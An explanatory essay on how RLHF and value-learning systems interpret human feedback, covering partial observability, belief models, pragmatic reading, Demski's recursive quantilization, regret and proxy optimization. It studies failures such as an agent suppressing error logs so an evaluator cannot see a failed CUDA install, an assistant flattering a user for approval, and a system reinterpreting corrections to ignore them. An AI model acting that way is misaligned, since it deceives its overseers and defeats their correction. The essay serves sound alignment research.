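In one example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips. The evaluator reads only the log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, so when the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failed installation or never attempted one. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely, the policy that suppresses errors scores best.

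Lang and colleagues call the amount by which something looks better than it is its overestimation error, and the amount by which it looks worse its underestimation error. They then define two kinds of failure, both relative to a policy that is truly the best:

- Deceptive inflation: the trained policy has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the person.
- Overjustification: the trained policy has a lower average underestimation error but is worth less.

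Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Overjustification is the less obvious failure, because the person ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. In a software example, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log by default. A very sceptical evaluator's feedback therefore favours a long, detailed log, even though the evaluator would rather not have one.

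Lang and colleagues prove that if training favours a policy that isn't truly the best over one that is, the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The result also covers direct preference optimization, which interprets people's choices in the same way. They call their model of the evaluator optimistic, since real people don't follow the Boltzmann model, and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

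### Modelling what the person believed

An obvious remedy is to treat feedback as evidence about what the person thought had happened. The daughter's 88% is good evidence about plan A without the fault. Valuing the real plan also requires an estimate of how much the fault lowers its value, which the learner can get from a case where she noticed the fault. Suppose she compares two plans that differ only in that one visibly leaves out the Sunday tablets, and she picks the faulty one about 5% of the time. By the Boltzmann formula, the omission lowers the plan's value by about 3 units, which gives the correct difference of −1.

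How far this can go depends on what the person's beliefs distinguish. Lang and colleagues assume that the learner knows these beliefs exactly and has unlimited comparisons. It can then recover $G$ up to a constant and up to any change $G'$ that some reward function could produce and for which

$$\sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G'(s) = 0 \quad \text{for every observation } o$$

Changes of this kind average to zero under the person's beliefs, so they never affect a choice. Lang and colleagues call the set of these changes the ambiguity. When the person can see all events, the ambiguity vanishes and ordinary identifiability with perfect data holds again.

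The ambiguity also disappears in the silent-log example, but it remains in the CUDA example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Feedback determines only the average value of the two cases. A learned function could therefore assign a very high value to success with suppressed errors, offset it with a low value for success without them, and still fit every choice. The best policy under that function might hide errors even if the learner modeled the evaluator's beliefs perfectly.

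Lang and colleagues tested both approaches on four versions of these examples with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A learner that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three of the four, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because, under their theory, some ambiguity remained.

People don't carry around probabilities for every possible course of events, however. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, meaning the general properties a person cares about. Their human belief model has four parts: a list of features, the true strength $\lambda(\xi)$ of each feature in a course of events $\xi$, the strength $\epsilon(o)$ that the person believes each feature has after observing $o$, and the set of weights $R$ that the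 person might conceivably put on the features. True value and feedback are then

$$G(\xi) = \langle \lambda(\xi), R\rangle, \qquad G_{\mathcal O}(o) = \langle \epsilon(o), R\rangle$$

where the brackets mean that each strength is multiplied by its weight and the results added up. The same weights appear in both formulas. A learner can work them out from the feedback and the believed strengths, then apply them to the true strengths, as with the Sunday tablets.

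Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if any change of weights that changes a true value also changes some of the feedback. This holds whenever the feature strengths of everything that could happen are combinations of strengths the person has at some point believed they saw.

Their example concerns code with four relevant features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. An evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Since she never believes she is looking at a vulnerability, her ratings are consistent with any weight on that feature, including a positive one. If she also rates a fifth piece and spots a vulnerability in it, her ratings determine the weight, even though she still misses the other vulnerability. This works only because the learner knows which vulnerability she missed.

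### Building a belief model from a foundation model

Nobody knows which features an evaluator has in mind, so Lang and Forré ask when a substitute belief model is good enough. A substitute covers the true belief model if, for any weights the evaluator might have, some weights in the substitute give the same true values and the same feedback. If the substitute is also complete, any of its weights that fit the feedback yield the right values, even if its features differ from the evaluator's.

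They suggest building such a substitute from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, and using its internal activations as features. Engineers would need two versions of the network. The first would process the full record of what happened. The second would process only what the evaluator saw, and would miss what the evaluator misses. Engineers would find weights that predict the feedback from the second version's activations, then apply the same weights to the first version's activations to score what really happened.

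This requires a single linear translation from the network's activations into the person's concepts that works for both the facts and the person's beliefs. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to map activations linearly onto concepts that people can interpret, which is some evidence that facts can be translated this way. The network also has to be capable enough to represent things the evaluator can't judge, such as whether a difficult proof is correct. And the evaluator has to see enough variety that she sometimes recognizes each harmful feature that could occur.

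Lang and Forré say that making a network share the evaluator's blind spots is the most speculative part of their proposal. They suggest telling the network to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using a less capable version from earlier in training. But a network can imitate a person's mistakes in its answers while its activations still reflect the truth, and some proposed lie detectors for AI depend on this.

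No imitation is needed when the evaluator lacks only information and the network could infer nothing more from the same view. Engineers could then fit the reward model to what the evaluator saw and later apply it to the full record. For the care plan, they would fit it to the pages the daughter read. This is a small change to ordinary RLHF and probably the most practical part of Lang and Forré's proposal, which is theoretical and includes no experiments. They also warn that comparisons provide a weaker guarantee than numerical ratings, because comparisons determine values only up to a constant and a foundation model's activations are not normalized in the way their proof needs.

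### Literal and pragmatic reading

A feedback model also needs to account for why someone gave one signal when they could have given another. Suppose the daughter reads the plan and writes, "Could Maria come on Tuesdays?" A system that interprets her literally learns only about Tuesdays, while a pragmatic system also considers what she could have written but didn't, and may conclude that she is happy with the plan for the other six days.

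John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposes building this kind of inference into AI systems. In *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy*, he defines a communication prior as the assumption that someone is choosing their words to communicate. In his example, Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and she wants Bob to know which. She can send only "My object is round", "My object is red" or "This is not a pipe". Taken literally, "My object is red" could mean the triangle or the circle. But Bob can reason that she would have said "round" if she had the circle, so she must have the triangle. By the same reasoning, "This is not a pipe", which literally rules out nothing, must mean the blue square.

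*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar idea in a simulated kitchen. A person knows which recipe she wants but can't tell the robot. In one scene she wants soup, but the robot at first believes she wants salad. She does nothing on a turn when she could have added spinach. A literal robot assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe, and fails to work out what she wants. A pragmatic robot assumes she knows it is unsure. It infers that she wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make that clear.

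To calculate this, Fisac and colleagues let the person's chance of choosing an action follow a Boltzmann formula in which the action's value depends partly on what the robot will learn from it. The robot updates its beliefs on the assumption that she chooses this way, and the algorithm looks for a pair of strategies in which each fits the other. With four possible recipes, the team cooked the right one this often:

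| Reliability of the simulated person | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Low ($b=1$) | 24% | 29% |
| Medium ($b=2.5$) | 38% | 70% |
| High ($b=5$) | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

The simulated person behaved exactly as the pragmatic robot assumed, but real people won't. When paired with the literal robot, she also ignored what it might infer, so part of the gain comes from her teaching. More than one pair of strategies can work. If a person presses a blue button to ask for a red object, a robot that expects this will fetch the right object, but a robot with the opposite convention will fetch the wrong one every time.

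Mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher can make a learner certain of the wrong answer. Suppose Alice isn't thinking about Bob and picks any true message at random. If she has the circle, she says "red" a third of the time, and a pragmatic Bob is then certain she has the triangle. If each object is equally likely, he is certain and wrong in 7 rounds out of 18. If Bob knew that she picked at random, he would make the same best guesses but would give the triangle only a 60% chance after hearing "red", so he would know to ask. The opposite mistake does much less harm here. If Alice is teaching and Bob takes her messages to be random, his best guess is still right every time, but he is less sure than he could be.

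*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that the asymmetry is general. A robot that mistakes a literal person for a teacher always does worse than one that takes a teacher literally. This follows from the definitions. The literal robot's strategy is the best response to a literal person, so treating that person as a teacher can't improve the result. A teacher chooses actions to suit a literal robot, so she can't do worse with it than a literal person would.

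Much everyday feedback isn't meant to teach. The daughter may have mentioned Tuesdays because Tuesday was the only day she looked at. A system that took her silence about Sunday as approval would treat the hidden fault as something she had endorsed.

### Accurate predictions and wrong values

Christiano argued that a model can predict people's choices well and still get their values wrong. Steinhardt and Evans add that in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's actions, the model with the wrong values may even predict better. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but small mistakes about how the work leads to the goal could easily push its accuracy below 99%. A learner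 that picks the more accurate model would then keep the one with the wrong values.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that richer data would expose the error, since people study differently for an exam than for fun. They agree that this could help but doubt that it always will. For many years, language models that ignored grammatical structure predicted text better than models that included it. One possible safeguard is to identify the predictions most closely tied to what the person values and check those especially carefully.

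Wrong assumptions about what a person knows cause similar problems. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. Similarly, a learner that assumes people remember their passwords will infer that someone who keeps forgetting theirs enjoys resetting it.

Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a procrastinator who has nine days to write a paper and starts on the last one. One learner assumed that she planned well apart from random errors. After she had waited six days, it was very confident that the paper was worth less to her than the effort of writing it. When she finally did the work, it attributed the delay to random error and returned roughly to its original estimate, having learned almost nothing about how much she cared about the paper. A second learner, which allowed for people giving too much weight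 to the present, never became confident that she didn't care.

People easily make allowances for each other's mistakes. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, showed participants animations of an agent trying to reach one of three coloured gems, some behind locked doors. In one, the agent used a key on the first door towards the red gem, could not open the second and got stuck. Participants recognized that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door. The Boltzmann model's estimate of the goal shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key. The model treats a mistake as an occasional slip in an otherwise complete plan, so it had no good way to represent an agent that had failed to think ahead.

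A model that included both limited planning and slips matched participants' judgements closely, with a correlation of 0.87 across all the animations. The Boltzmann model did slightly better on the animations that contained only slips. It is a reasonable feedback model for slips, but engineers often apply it to all kinds of mistakes.

### How far a small error carries

No feedback model will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model can change the learned values. Lang and colleagues show that if the person's true beliefs leave no ambiguity about the values, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs changes the inferred values by at most an amount proportional to the error. The constant of proportionality can be very large, though, when the beliefs barely distinguish the outcomes that matter.

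In the earlier example, the missing tablets cost the daughter 3 units. If she is 90% sure that the tablets are missing in the plans the learner uses to find this cost, she marks those plans down by 2.7 units. A learner that assumes she was certain infers a cost of 2.7 and still correctly ranks plan B above plan A. If the page is vague and she thinks there is only a 10% chance that the tablets are missing, she marks the plans down by 0.3. A learner that assumes 20% infers a cost of 1.5 and recommends plan A. The learner is wrong about her belief by ten percentage points in both cases, but only the second error changes its recommendation. Lang and Forré's guarantee for covering models assumes exact coverage, and they leave an approximate version to future work.

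Leaving out a whole aspect of how people behave can do more damage than getting its details wrong. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated demonstrators who were still learning how a small grid world worked. An algorithm that assumed their behaviour was fixed had to infer the true reward function from 25 possibilities, and after 181 demonstrations it gave the right one barely more probability than the 4% expected from a random guess. Assuming that experienced demonstrators were still learning did similar harm. When the demonstrators were learning and the algorithm allowed for it, it usually inferred well even if it had the details of their learning wrong. The inferences suffered most in the earliest demonstrations, which supports the common practice of letting people try a task before researchers start recording their feedback.

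## Learning how to interpret feedback

Demski proposed in late 2020 that a system should learn its feedback model, and learn how to learn it, rather than rely on engineers to repair the model by hand whenever they notice a fault. Its designers would treat no level of this learning as final. He describes this as learning without a gold standard, which in statistics is a measure that people accept as good enough to check other estimates against. He thinks copying people's assumptions would get a learner 99% of the way, but not all the way, because people don't fully endorse their own reactions. He treats whether 99% is enough for safety as a separate question.

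### Corrections at three levels

Suppose the assistant redrafts the mother's care plan every month, and the daughter sends it three messages:

- "Move Thursday's visit to ten o'clock." This changes an answer.
- "Don't judge a rota only by its cost. Count how many different people come to the house." This changes how the assistant judges answers, including rotas she will never see.
- "When I approve a plan after ten at night, I've only checked the dates." This changes how the assistant reads her feedback.

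The message about late nights also changes how the assistant should interpret feedback she has already given. If she approved six earlier plans late at night, the assistant should stop treating those approvals as evidence that she liked the rotas and treat them as evidence about the dates alone. Standard training can't take such a message into account because its feedback model is fixed.

She may be wrong about herself. Perhaps she reads late-night plans carefully and just feels guilty about them. So the assistant needs some view of how far to trust people's descriptions of their own habits. She could correct that view too, and there is no obvious level at which these corrections should stop.

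### Demski's criteria

Demski listed nine criteria for a system that learns in this way. The last row of the table combines three of them, all about feedback on reasoning. A loss function is the formula that training is meant to minimize.

| Criterion | What it requires | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| No perfect feedback | The system can learn even if any single piece of data may be corrupt | One careless approval counts as beyond doubt |
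| Uncertain feedback | People can give feedback without claiming to be certain | A hunch counts as much as a certainty |
| Reinterpretable feedback | The system can form and revise detailed hypotheses about what feedback means | A bias that runs through all the feedback becomes part of the learned values |
| No perfect loss function | Nobody has to supply a formula, at any level, that is safe to optimize fully | The system exploits the gap between the formula and what people meant |
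| Learning at all levels | The system learns values, how to learn values, how to learn that, and so on | A mistake at whichever level the designers fixed becomes permanent |
| Sharing between levels | Lessons from one level carry over to the others | Higher levels get too little feedback to settle anything, which also blocks learning lower down |
| Feedback on the whole reasoning process | People can criticize any part of how the system reached an answer, and it generalizes from the criticism | Bad reasoning survives behind acceptable answers, or in a supervising part that nobody supervises |

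Demski considers two ways to express uncertain feedback. In a Jeffrey update, the person states the probability that the system should end up with. With virtual evidence, the person states only how strongly the evidence supports or opposes a claim. Suppose the daughter has a hunch that her mother dislikes the new carer, and she is nine times as likely to have that hunch if it is right as if it is wrong. An assistant that was undecided should now be 90% sure that the mother dislikes the carer. One that was already 99% sure should become about 99.9% sure. A Jeffrey update to 90% would instead lower its confidence when the daughter meant to raise it. Later evidence can still change the assistant's mind. If three cheerful visits follow, each three times as likely if her mother likes the carer as if she doesn't, the initially undecided assistant's confidence falls from 90% to 25%.

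Neither method lets a system discover that feedback doesn't mean what it appears to mean. Demski's examples include feedback that gets worse just before lunch, and people who call something "weird" when they mean "bad". A system may also come to reject a whole way of categorizing things, such as classifying plants as "fruit or vegetable", but it should still keep what it learned from labels that used the distinction.

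The criteria about loss functions and levels come from a recurring problem. Designers who can't write down human values can have a system learn them, but then they have to specify how it learns. If they get this wrong, the system may manipulate the people who give the feedback, or wirehead, meaning it takes control of the reward signal. Armstrong proposes giving the learner the right prior information. Demski thinks this just moves the problem, because designers then need a way to obtain that information and a loss function for learning it. He thinks each step back makes some progress but leaves a new formula to specify. He would like a single system to learn all the levels, which is feasible only if the levels have a lot in common, such as a preference for simple explanations.

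### Feedback on reasoning

Judging a system's answers can't always reveal what is wrong with its reasoning. Suppose the assistant comes to believe that a good plan is whatever the daughter will approve. This belief predicts her approvals perfectly, including those she gives because the assistant flattered her, so none of her ratings can be evidence against it. But if she can see the assistant's reasoning, she can object to it choosing its wording to make her more likely to agree.

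Deleting a hypothesis that people object to teaches the system very little by itself. For example, an assistant might give 40% probability to one manipulative hypothesis, 40% to a near copy of it and 20% to an honest one. If people delete the first and the assistant scales up the remaining probabilities to total 100%, the near copy rises to 67%. Demski therefore wants the system to learn from each deletion what kind of hypothesis people object to.

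A second component could learn to recognize bad hypotheses and oversee the first. But then nobody can give feedback on the second component's reasoning, which may be just as bad. A reader of *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* suggested a component that reads a log of the system's thoughts, judges them and modifies the system, occasionally including itself. Demski agreed that the obstacle might not take many years to overcome, but he explained why it isn't trivial. If hypotheses also judge hypotheses, the system's confidence in a hypothesis can depend on its existing confidence in that same hypothesis. Each new observation then shifts some hypotheses directly and others because the hypotheses that judge them have gained or lost weight. Demski didn't know how this should work, and he thought it seemed to conflict with the ordinary rule for updating probabilities.

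All of this assumes that people can see the reasoning. Demski acknowledges that this would require powerful tools for looking inside a model, and that the model would have to generalize from simple cases people understand to harder ones they don't. If people can see only some of the reasoning and penalize the bad reasoning they see, training may favour a system that stops reasoning that way, but it may equally favour one that continues where people can't see it.

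### Free to reinterpret, unable to ignore

Two of Demski's requirements are in tension. One, which he calls robust listening, is that the system must never reach a state where it ignores people entirely, so that they can always correct it when it goes wrong. The other, arbitrary reinterpretation, allows the system to completely revise its view of what people meant.

A system that is completely free to reinterpret feedback can explain away any of it. The daughter writes, "Stop moving Mum's visits." The assistant has decided that she complains when she is tired, so it attributes the message to tiredness and moves another visit. She complains again, which makes it more confident that she is tired. A system that takes every message literally avoids this problem, but it can't use what she said about her late-night approvals.

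### Recursive quantilization

Demski's attempt to satisfy both demands starts from a quantilizer, a system that optimizes only mildly. It needs a value function, which ranks the options, and a safe distribution, which is a way of choosing options at random that very rarely leads to catastrophe. The top-ranked option may rank first only because of a flaw in the value function, so a quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the safe distribution. If $q$ is 10%, it might take a hundred care plans like those human planners write, rank them, and choose one of the best ten at random.

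In the recursive version, the options are whole question-answering systems. People can ask such a system for a care plan, but they can also ask it how to judge other systems, or which systems would be safe to choose from. *Recursive Quantilizers II* describes an ideal procedure with unlimited computing power:

1. People supply a first safe distribution of systems and a first value function. This value function reads feedback naively. It might turn explicit ratings into a score and ignore written comments.
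2. A quantilizer uses these two to produce a new distribution of systems.
3. The procedure draws two systems from the new distribution, independently of each other. One proposes a better value function and the other a better safe distribution.
4. A quantilizer uses the two proposals to produce the next distribution.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until another round makes no difference.

The procedure allows later value functions to reinterpret the feedback, because every value function has access to the full record. The first value function takes the daughter's late-night approvals at face value. A system that gets through the first round may understand her comment about those approvals, and can then propose a value function that discounts them.

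People keep their influence through the first round. If they see a system do something stupid, they can add explicit feedback against it, and the first round then rules out systems that behave like that. They can also give feedback against systems that judge such behaviour in others too leniently, and against systems that tolerate the lenient ones. Demski concludes that the result depends fully on a literal reading of the feedback and is also fully the product of a more careful reading. Since the proposals come from separate draws, no system judges itself.

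His first version, a few weeks earlier, lacked this rereading and turned each piece of feedback into a change to the system once and for all. A harmful system at the start could also select innocent-looking successors with subtle faults and then disappear, so people who inspected the final systems would not find it. In the revised version, people also label examples of code and individual steps of reasoning as bad, and train the systems to make such judgements about each other.

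Nobody could run the ideal procedure, so the practical version trains a model that takes less compute to run to approximate the result of each round before the next begins, much as iterated amplification does. People would also add feedback along the way, which Demski thinks puts robust listening at serious risk. A partly trained system may become confident that people are mistaken about something important and stop learning from their feedback on it. Early in training, he would often restart from scratch with all the feedback collected so far.

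Shah saw a dilemma in this. If the order of feedback matters, bad early feedback can lock the system into a bad way of interpreting everything that follows. If the order doesn't matter, he couldn't see how the system's interpretation would improve over time. In the comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski answered that a restart pools all the feedback. The system would interpret the whole pool naively in the first round and a little better in each later round, whatever order the feedback arrived in. Shah was not persuaded, and they left the point unresolved.

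Demski seems right about order, although he admits that constant restarts would be impractical. But even with a restart, the naive reading still determines which systems survive to do the later, better reading. If nearly every family skims page four, the first round will favour systems whose values match what skimming families approve. Those systems then have to work out that families skim. They may do so if the pool contains enough explicit feedback about skimming, but otherwise they may never look for it.

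### How the risk multiplies

A quantilizer's appeal is that it comes with a guarantee. Let $c$ be the probability of catastrophe in the safe distribution. In the worst case, every catastrophic option ranks within the top fraction $q$, and the quantilizer chooses at random within that fraction, so

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) \le \frac{c}{q}$$

Optimizing harder means choosing a smaller $q$, which raises the bound in proportion to $1/q$. If $c$ is one in a million and $q$ is 1%, the risk is at most one in ten thousand.

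Recursive quantilization does this again and again. In the simplest case, each round's output becomes the safe distribution for the next round, and after $n$ rounds the bound is $c/q^n$:

| Round | Catastrophe probability going in, at most | Bound coming out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 3 | 1% | 100% |

After three rounds the bound reaches 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything, though the true risk of catastrophe may be lower. Milder optimization only delays this. With $q$ at 50%, the bound doubles each round and reaches 100% in round 20.

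Demski pointed out the problem himself and hoped for a better argument. Each round should improve the value functions, so later systems should be better at recognizing and avoiding catastrophes. If the first round adds a risk of 0.01% and every later round adds half as much as the one before, the total stays below 0.02%, however many rounds there are. But he couldn't show that the value functions would improve fast enough for this to happen.

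He also doubted that anyone could supply the first safe distribution. Ordinary quantilizers rely on random choices being mostly harmless, if mediocre. Here, a randomly chosen bad value function selects a bad system, which then proposes the value function or safe distribution for the next round, and nothing corrects the error. There may also be many coherent sets of values besides the one people want. Suppose one randomly drawn system in a billion is capable and has the right values, while ten in a billion are capable and have other values. To find the good one, the quantilizer needs a $q$ of about one in a billion, but $c$ is already ten times as large, so the bound gives no guarantee.

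In the comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski suggested two repairs. One is to start from a system that is already good and sample only systems close to it. Good systems could then be arbitrarily rare overall, provided that small changes to a good one are rarely catastrophic. But "close" is hard to define. A system might answer nearly every question as before and still prefer a successor with values opposite to its own. A better definition would also compare the answers of the systems it would select, and of the systems those would select, but each added comparison makes sampling much harder.

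The other repair is to require improvement at every step and stop when the procedure can't safely find any. Each new system might have to do better on several measures at once, including how sound its reasoning looks, and perhaps halve the chance of catastrophe. But earlier systems have to estimate that chance, so one bad estimate could allow a disaster. Demski said he hadn't worked out how the risk would accumulate under this rule.

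Demski suspected that quantilizers might be the wrong starting point even before he suggested these repairs, and risk was not his only reason. Quantilizers choose one system at a time, so they can't easily combine several experts who each understand part of a problem. Each round also rebuilds its account of good reasoning from scratch, with no guarantee that successive accounts fit together.

### Whether every level needs learning

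There are also reasons to doubt the criteria, though the failure of one scheme doesn't show that they are impossible to meet. Jérémy argued in a June 2021 review, written on behalf of himself, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, that learning what feedback really means only restates the problem. The system needs feedback on its interpretations, and by Demski's own account nobody can fully trust that feedback either. Merging the levels assumes that together they hold a finite amount of useful information. A system that examines itself may also reach conclusions that depend heavily on where it started. Demski had already acknowledged a similar problem in his first scheme, which would have many "crazy" stable end points, so people couldn't just take one and hope that it was useful and harmless.

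Shah had a more practical doubt about whether people could give good feedback at high levels. He observed that when people think about how to think, they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. Demski agreed that this was a significant barrier, but he wanted a system that could handle feedback at any level without requiring people to supply it at every level. Shah then asked whether Demski would accept a limit of five levels if people's feedback turned out to be useless from the sixth level up.

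Demski replied that it would depend on why they were useless. If they just couldn't hold so many levels in mind, the system should reason as if it had the feedback they would give with a better working memory. This needs care, because the most natural extrapolation from people's confusion at high levels is more confusion.

He also explained in more detail how a correction at one level could spread to others. Suppose people correct how a system learns from late-night approvals. The correction is added to the data used to score every candidate system. If a candidate gets it wrong, the error probably comes from an internal part that the candidate also uses at other levels, since a compact system can't keep separate parts for each. The correction is also an example of how to judge a way of learning, which is a skill one level up. Advice on reasoning with probabilities applies directly at every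 level. This is a plausible account of how neural networks generalize, but *Recursive Quantilizers II* and its comments include no experiment that tests it.

Shah wasn't convinced that any of this machinery was necessary, because he thought training with a crude feedback model could still produce a careful system. His example was a project that trained language models to summarize text, using the Boltzmann model to learn from comparisons. He suggested that the same method could train GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, to read instructions pragmatically. The model could apply that skill at any level, as people do with their own rules of thumb. He thought the remaining difficulty was whether the network had learned the intended concept.

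Present-day assistants give this some support, since they often work out what a badly worded request means even though the formulas used to train them include nothing about wording. But an assistant can understand the daughter's message about late nights in conversation while its developer still counts late-night approvals at face value. Further training would then reward plans that look good to tired people, and might weaken the careful reading that Shah was relying on.

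Demski thought that any fixed way of interpreting feedback would fail as systems became more capable. Under the Boltzmann model, the most probable action is always the best one, which is wrong wherever mistakes are more common than correct choices. He gave the example of judges who are said to be harsher just before lunch. People can agree that such judgements are unreliable, but a system that learns only from the judgements cannot use that agreement.

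Shah accepted that a fixed way of interpreting feedback would be brittle for a sufficiently powerful system. But he expected one to work for systems well beyond human ability, and wanted people to revise it as capability grew. Demski thought this looked like the beginning of his own proposal. He argued that designers move from writing safe behaviour by hand to writing loss functions, then replace those with value learning, and will eventually want to automate this kind of step as well. Shah said he was "super on board" with the aim of not fixing the number of levels, but he couldn't see how Demski's scheme improved on learning from comparisons.

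They still disagreed about whether people would notice in time that a feedback model needed revising. Demski worried that a system might be more capable than it appears. GPT-3 could imitate many different writers, which suggested to him that it had more ability than any single imitation revealed. If engineers underestimate a system, they may keep using a feedback model that is no longer adequate for it. Demski also acknowledged a difficulty with revising the model automatically. A scheme like his may need to start from a system so competent and well-intentioned that building it would already solve most of the problem. If Shah is right that people can align gradually more capable systems as their tools improve, one of those systems could be the starting point.

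## How much error good outcomes can tolerate

Shah thinks a crude feedback model can be good enough, and whether he is right depends on how much harm its remaining errors do. Regret measures that harm. If $V(a)$ is the true value of an action and the system chooses $\hat a$, then

$$\text{regret} = \max_{a} V(a) - V(\hat a)$$

A method meets the good-enough standard if its regret stays small, or if people notice the loss and stop it before it does lasting damage. Developers often judge a reward model by its average error, which is a poor guide to regret.

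### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose an assistant chooses among 10,000 care plans using a reward model that scores 9,900 of them correctly. The other 100 save money by leaving the mother alone at night, and the model overrates each of them by 1 unit, so its average error is only 0.01. If the best plan is worth 1 and each bad plan is worth 0.01, the bad plans score 1.01. An assistant that always picks the highest-scoring plan will therefore pick a bad one and lose 0.99 units of value.

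A less thorough assistant does better. If it draws a few plans at random and submits the one with the highest score, its chance of submitting a bad plan depends on how many it draws:

| Plans drawn | Chance of submitting a bad one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

The largest error does give a guarantee. Let $S$ be the score and $a^*$ the truly best plan. The model never overrates a plan by more than 1 and never underrates one, so

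$$V(\hat a) \ge S(\hat a) - 1 \ge S(a^*) - 1 \ge V(a^*) - 1$$

and the assistant can't lose more than one unit. If a model can be wrong by up to $\epsilon$ in either direction, the limit is $2\epsilon$. Some errors cost nothing at all. Underrating a terrible plan is harmless, because the assistant wasn't going to choose it anyway.

One speaker in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue, concludes that an approximation is fine as long as it is roughly right everywhere. He thinks the trouble comes from regions where human ratings are wildly wrong. The other speaker answers that ordinary imprecision can be enough to cause trouble. At twenty, the second speaker tried to read as many pages a day as possible and ended up reading lighter books. The measure failed even though light books were familiar. The two cases are alike in terms of regret, because in both a search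 found the overrated options, but people are more likely to spot the problem when the options are familiar.

Testing the reward model on more data of the same kind may not reveal the problem. If the starting model writes a certain sort of plan once in 10,000 attempts, an error of 1 on every such plan adds only 0.0001 to the average error on its output. Training can then make those plans common. Low error on the training data therefore doesn't guarantee low regret unless the data cover the plans that the trained policy will favour.

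### When the objective leaves something out

An objective can also be wrong because it omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes. A person wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. A system maximizes a proxy, a stand-in objective that counts only some of the attributes. If the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because the system could otherwise still take resources from an omitted attribute and use them to increase one that counts.

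In their example, the designer of a recommender system cares equally about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, but the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 2 each of revenue and engagement and about 6.8 each of diversity and well-being, for a true total of 17.6. As it shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the true total rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls. If no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with no diversity or well-being and a true total of 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, from 4 to 14.1.

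Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that true value eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth considers the condition about pushing the world to be both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't show that things get worse. In his example, people value happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ equally, neither can go below zero, and limited resources mean that $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. A system that maximizes happiness alone ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. The total falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world began with 3 of each, but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if it began with 2 of each. The condition is too strong because it excludes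 anyone who thinks there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a simpler condition under which maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they started. The proxy omits something that isn't at its minimum today, and any possible world where that thing is at its minimum would be worse than today's. This seems to fit many real cases, including that of the mother, for whom no saving would make up for never seeing a familiar face.

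His example also shows that regret isn't the only sensible measure of loss. The best possible total is 6.64, so the happiness proxy has a regret of about 2.4 whatever the starting point. But people who began with 2 of each are still better off using it than doing nothing. All these results concern the long run, so they don't show how soon a proxy will start to do harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the system to hold constant everything the proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. The assistant could then cut the cost of the care plan as long as it didn't change who comes to the house. But someone has to know what the proxy omits, or else forbid nearly all change. The second is for people to revise the proxy regularly, so that it always covers what currently matters most relative to the resources it uses. If the system wastes nothing and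 takes small enough steps between revisions, each step makes things better.

Neth objects that this second remedy requires people to measure how much each attribute matters, even though they use proxies because they can't measure this. He suggests a less demanding version in which people only need to know whether things are getting better or worse, and stop the system when they get worse. This version may not help, since a bad proxy can do harm from the first step. It also requires a system that lets people switch it off.

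### Staying close to the starting policy

The penalty in the RLHF objective can limit the damage even when nobody notices a fault. The policy that maximizes this objective takes the starting probability of each response, multiplies it by $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the score and $\tau$ the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model writes a dangerous plan 1% of the time. The reward model gives dangerous plans one unit more than the others, which all score the same. After training, dangerous plans appear this often:

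| Strength of the penalty, $\tau$ | Share of dangerous plans |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

The penalty would hold back an unusually good plan in the same way, because it doesn't depend on whether the extra unit is real. Developers who choose $\tau$ decide how much real improvement to give up for protection against errors they don't know about.

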